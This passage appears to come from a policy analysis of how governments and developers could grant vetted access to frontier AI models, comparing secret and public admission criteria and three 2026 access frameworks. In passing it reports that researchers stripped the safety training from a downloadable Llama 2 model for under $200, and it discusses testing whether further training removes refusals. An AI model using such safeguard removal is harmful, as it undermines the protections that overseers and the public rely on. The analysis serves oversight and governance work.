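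Suppose 200 organisations apply and one is malicious. If the criteria are public, every honest applicant gets in, and the malicious one has a 30% chance of getting in. If the criteria are secret, that chance falls to 20%, but officials also refuse about 40 honest applicants, a fifth of the total, because those applicants didn't know what evidence to send. If each refusal loses $390,000 of benefit, as in the earlier illustration about Project Glasswing, the refusals cost about $15.5 million. Secrecy reduces the chance of admitting the malicious applicant by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a malicious partner would do more than about $155 million of harm.

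The answer changes if the criteria are easy to fake. If publishing them raised the malicious applicant's chance of admission from 20% to 80%, secrecy would be worthwhile for damage above about $26 million. A malicious partner with an advanced cyber model might do that much. But as with Glasswing, an intruder or a rogue employee is the likelier danger. Published security requirements might help against either, but hiding the entry criteria would not.

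Secret criteria also encourage gaming through lobbying. An applicant that doesn't know what evidence to supply has good reason to find someone who knows the officials. Large companies already employ lobbyists and former officials, while a rural hospital probably doesn't. Only the best-connected applicants then learn the criteria, and their lobbying changes the decision without making them any more trustworthy.

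Detecting favouritism requires knowing both who was selected and who was eligible. Suppose 10% of eligible companies employ a lobbyist close to the White House, and six of the 20 selected partners do. If officials had chosen at random, six or more of the 20 would have such a lobbyist only about 1% of the time. That would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove favouritism, since companies with lobbyists may also run more important infrastructure. Outsiders could not do this calculation for Sol's first customers, because OpenAI had not named them and the government had not defined who was eligible.

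Hiding partners' names is easier to justify than hiding the criteria, because attackers who want the model could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal. But Anthropic named 11 of Glasswing's launch partners, so it evidently considered that risk acceptable for well-defended companies. For smaller partners, the government could give the names to an inspector general or a congressional committee and publish only totals by industry and size.

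### Three proposals with published rules

Three proposals from 2026 would make more of the rules public, though they deal with different kinds of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out rules for outside evaluators, drawn up by a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends changes to the June order. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would sort all AI systems into three tiers.

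| Proposal | What it classifies | Main proxies | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSI taskforce | Access for outside evaluators | How deeply the evaluator can inspect or change the model | Developers and evaluators, who divide the security controls between them |
| Federation of American Scientists | Models, and organisations that want early access | A cyber benchmark for models; an organisation's function for partners | Federally funded research centres as assessors of models, with federal agencies deciding |
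| Three-tier model | AI systems, and the conditions for using them | Capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and safety record | An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute |

### The RUSI taskforce's access levels

The taskforce drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and had Google's support. It uses three levels of access:

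- At the first level, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, but sees only basic documentation.
- At the second, the evaluator also gets partial information about the model's internal workings and can train it further.
- At the third, the evaluator gets everything, including the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

Hurel and colleagues give indicative ratings of how severe seven security risks are for each type of access. The risks include theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work has ended. They match these risks with technical, procedural or contractual controls. Checking whether a model refuses a dangerous request may need only the first level of access, while checking whether further training removes its refusals needs the second. The stricter controls therefore fall on evaluators who could do more damage,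 much as the supercomputer schemes review larger requests more closely.

This framework mainly ranks levels of access and leaves open which evaluators deserve trust. It covers independent researchers and evaluation companies but excludes government regulators, so it would not settle whether AISI should get a model. Its principle of giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, would also suit trusted partners. For example, a bank that wants to scan its own code doesn't need the model's weights.

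### The three-tier model

Toh and Jain's first tier, for learning, contains systems of limited capability that anyone could use anonymously. The second, for research and development, would require registration and identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. The third contains the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use. Nobody could download the weights of a third-tier model, in contrast to the reported American exemption for open models. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a downloadable Llama 2 model for under $200.

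They estimate capability from training compute, ordinary benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. The tests for dangerous capabilities get the most weight at the boundary between the second and third tiers. They rate autonomy from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or modify its own deployment. A system used in a field such as aviation or biological design also gets a higher tier.

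The developer's declared purpose is the easiest of these proxies to fake, but a developer gains little by faking it. A system gets the highest tier that any of the four measures indicates, so calling a powerful agent an educational tool doesn't lower its tier. This rule catches more dangerous systems but also raises more false alarms. If the measures' errors are independent and each measure misses a dangerous system 40% of the time, all four miss it only about 3% of the time. But if each wrongly puts a harmless system in the top tier 5% of the time, about 19% of harmless systems end up there.

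The criteria for users are much vaguer than those for systems. Access to the third tier would depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility and technical safeguards, but a regulator would still have to decide what counts as evidence of each. Applicants would know more about how to qualify than they do under the current American system, but less than they would from Anthropic's list of accepted credentials.

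### Outside assessors for the June order

The Federation of American Scientists addresses the order most directly. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, consult the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency before publishing criteria for trusted partners based on an organisation's function. A water utility might qualify because it runs a system that many people depend on. A utility's function is easy to verify from public records and hard to fake, but it gives little evidence of how well the utility protects its accounts, so NIST would need a separate security requirement.

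The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors for the model test. The benchmark could stay classified because these centres already have secure facilities and the necessary staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that the centres would be impartial because they don't depend on money from AI developers. However, they depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. They could catch technical mistakes in the benchmark, but they may be slow to accuse their sponsor of favouring a company.

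An extra assessor also takes time. If the government keeps to its 30 days and an assessor uses 20 of them, the NSA has ten left to reach a decision. Writing the criteria for partners needn't use any of the 30 days, because NIST could do it once, before any particular model arrives.
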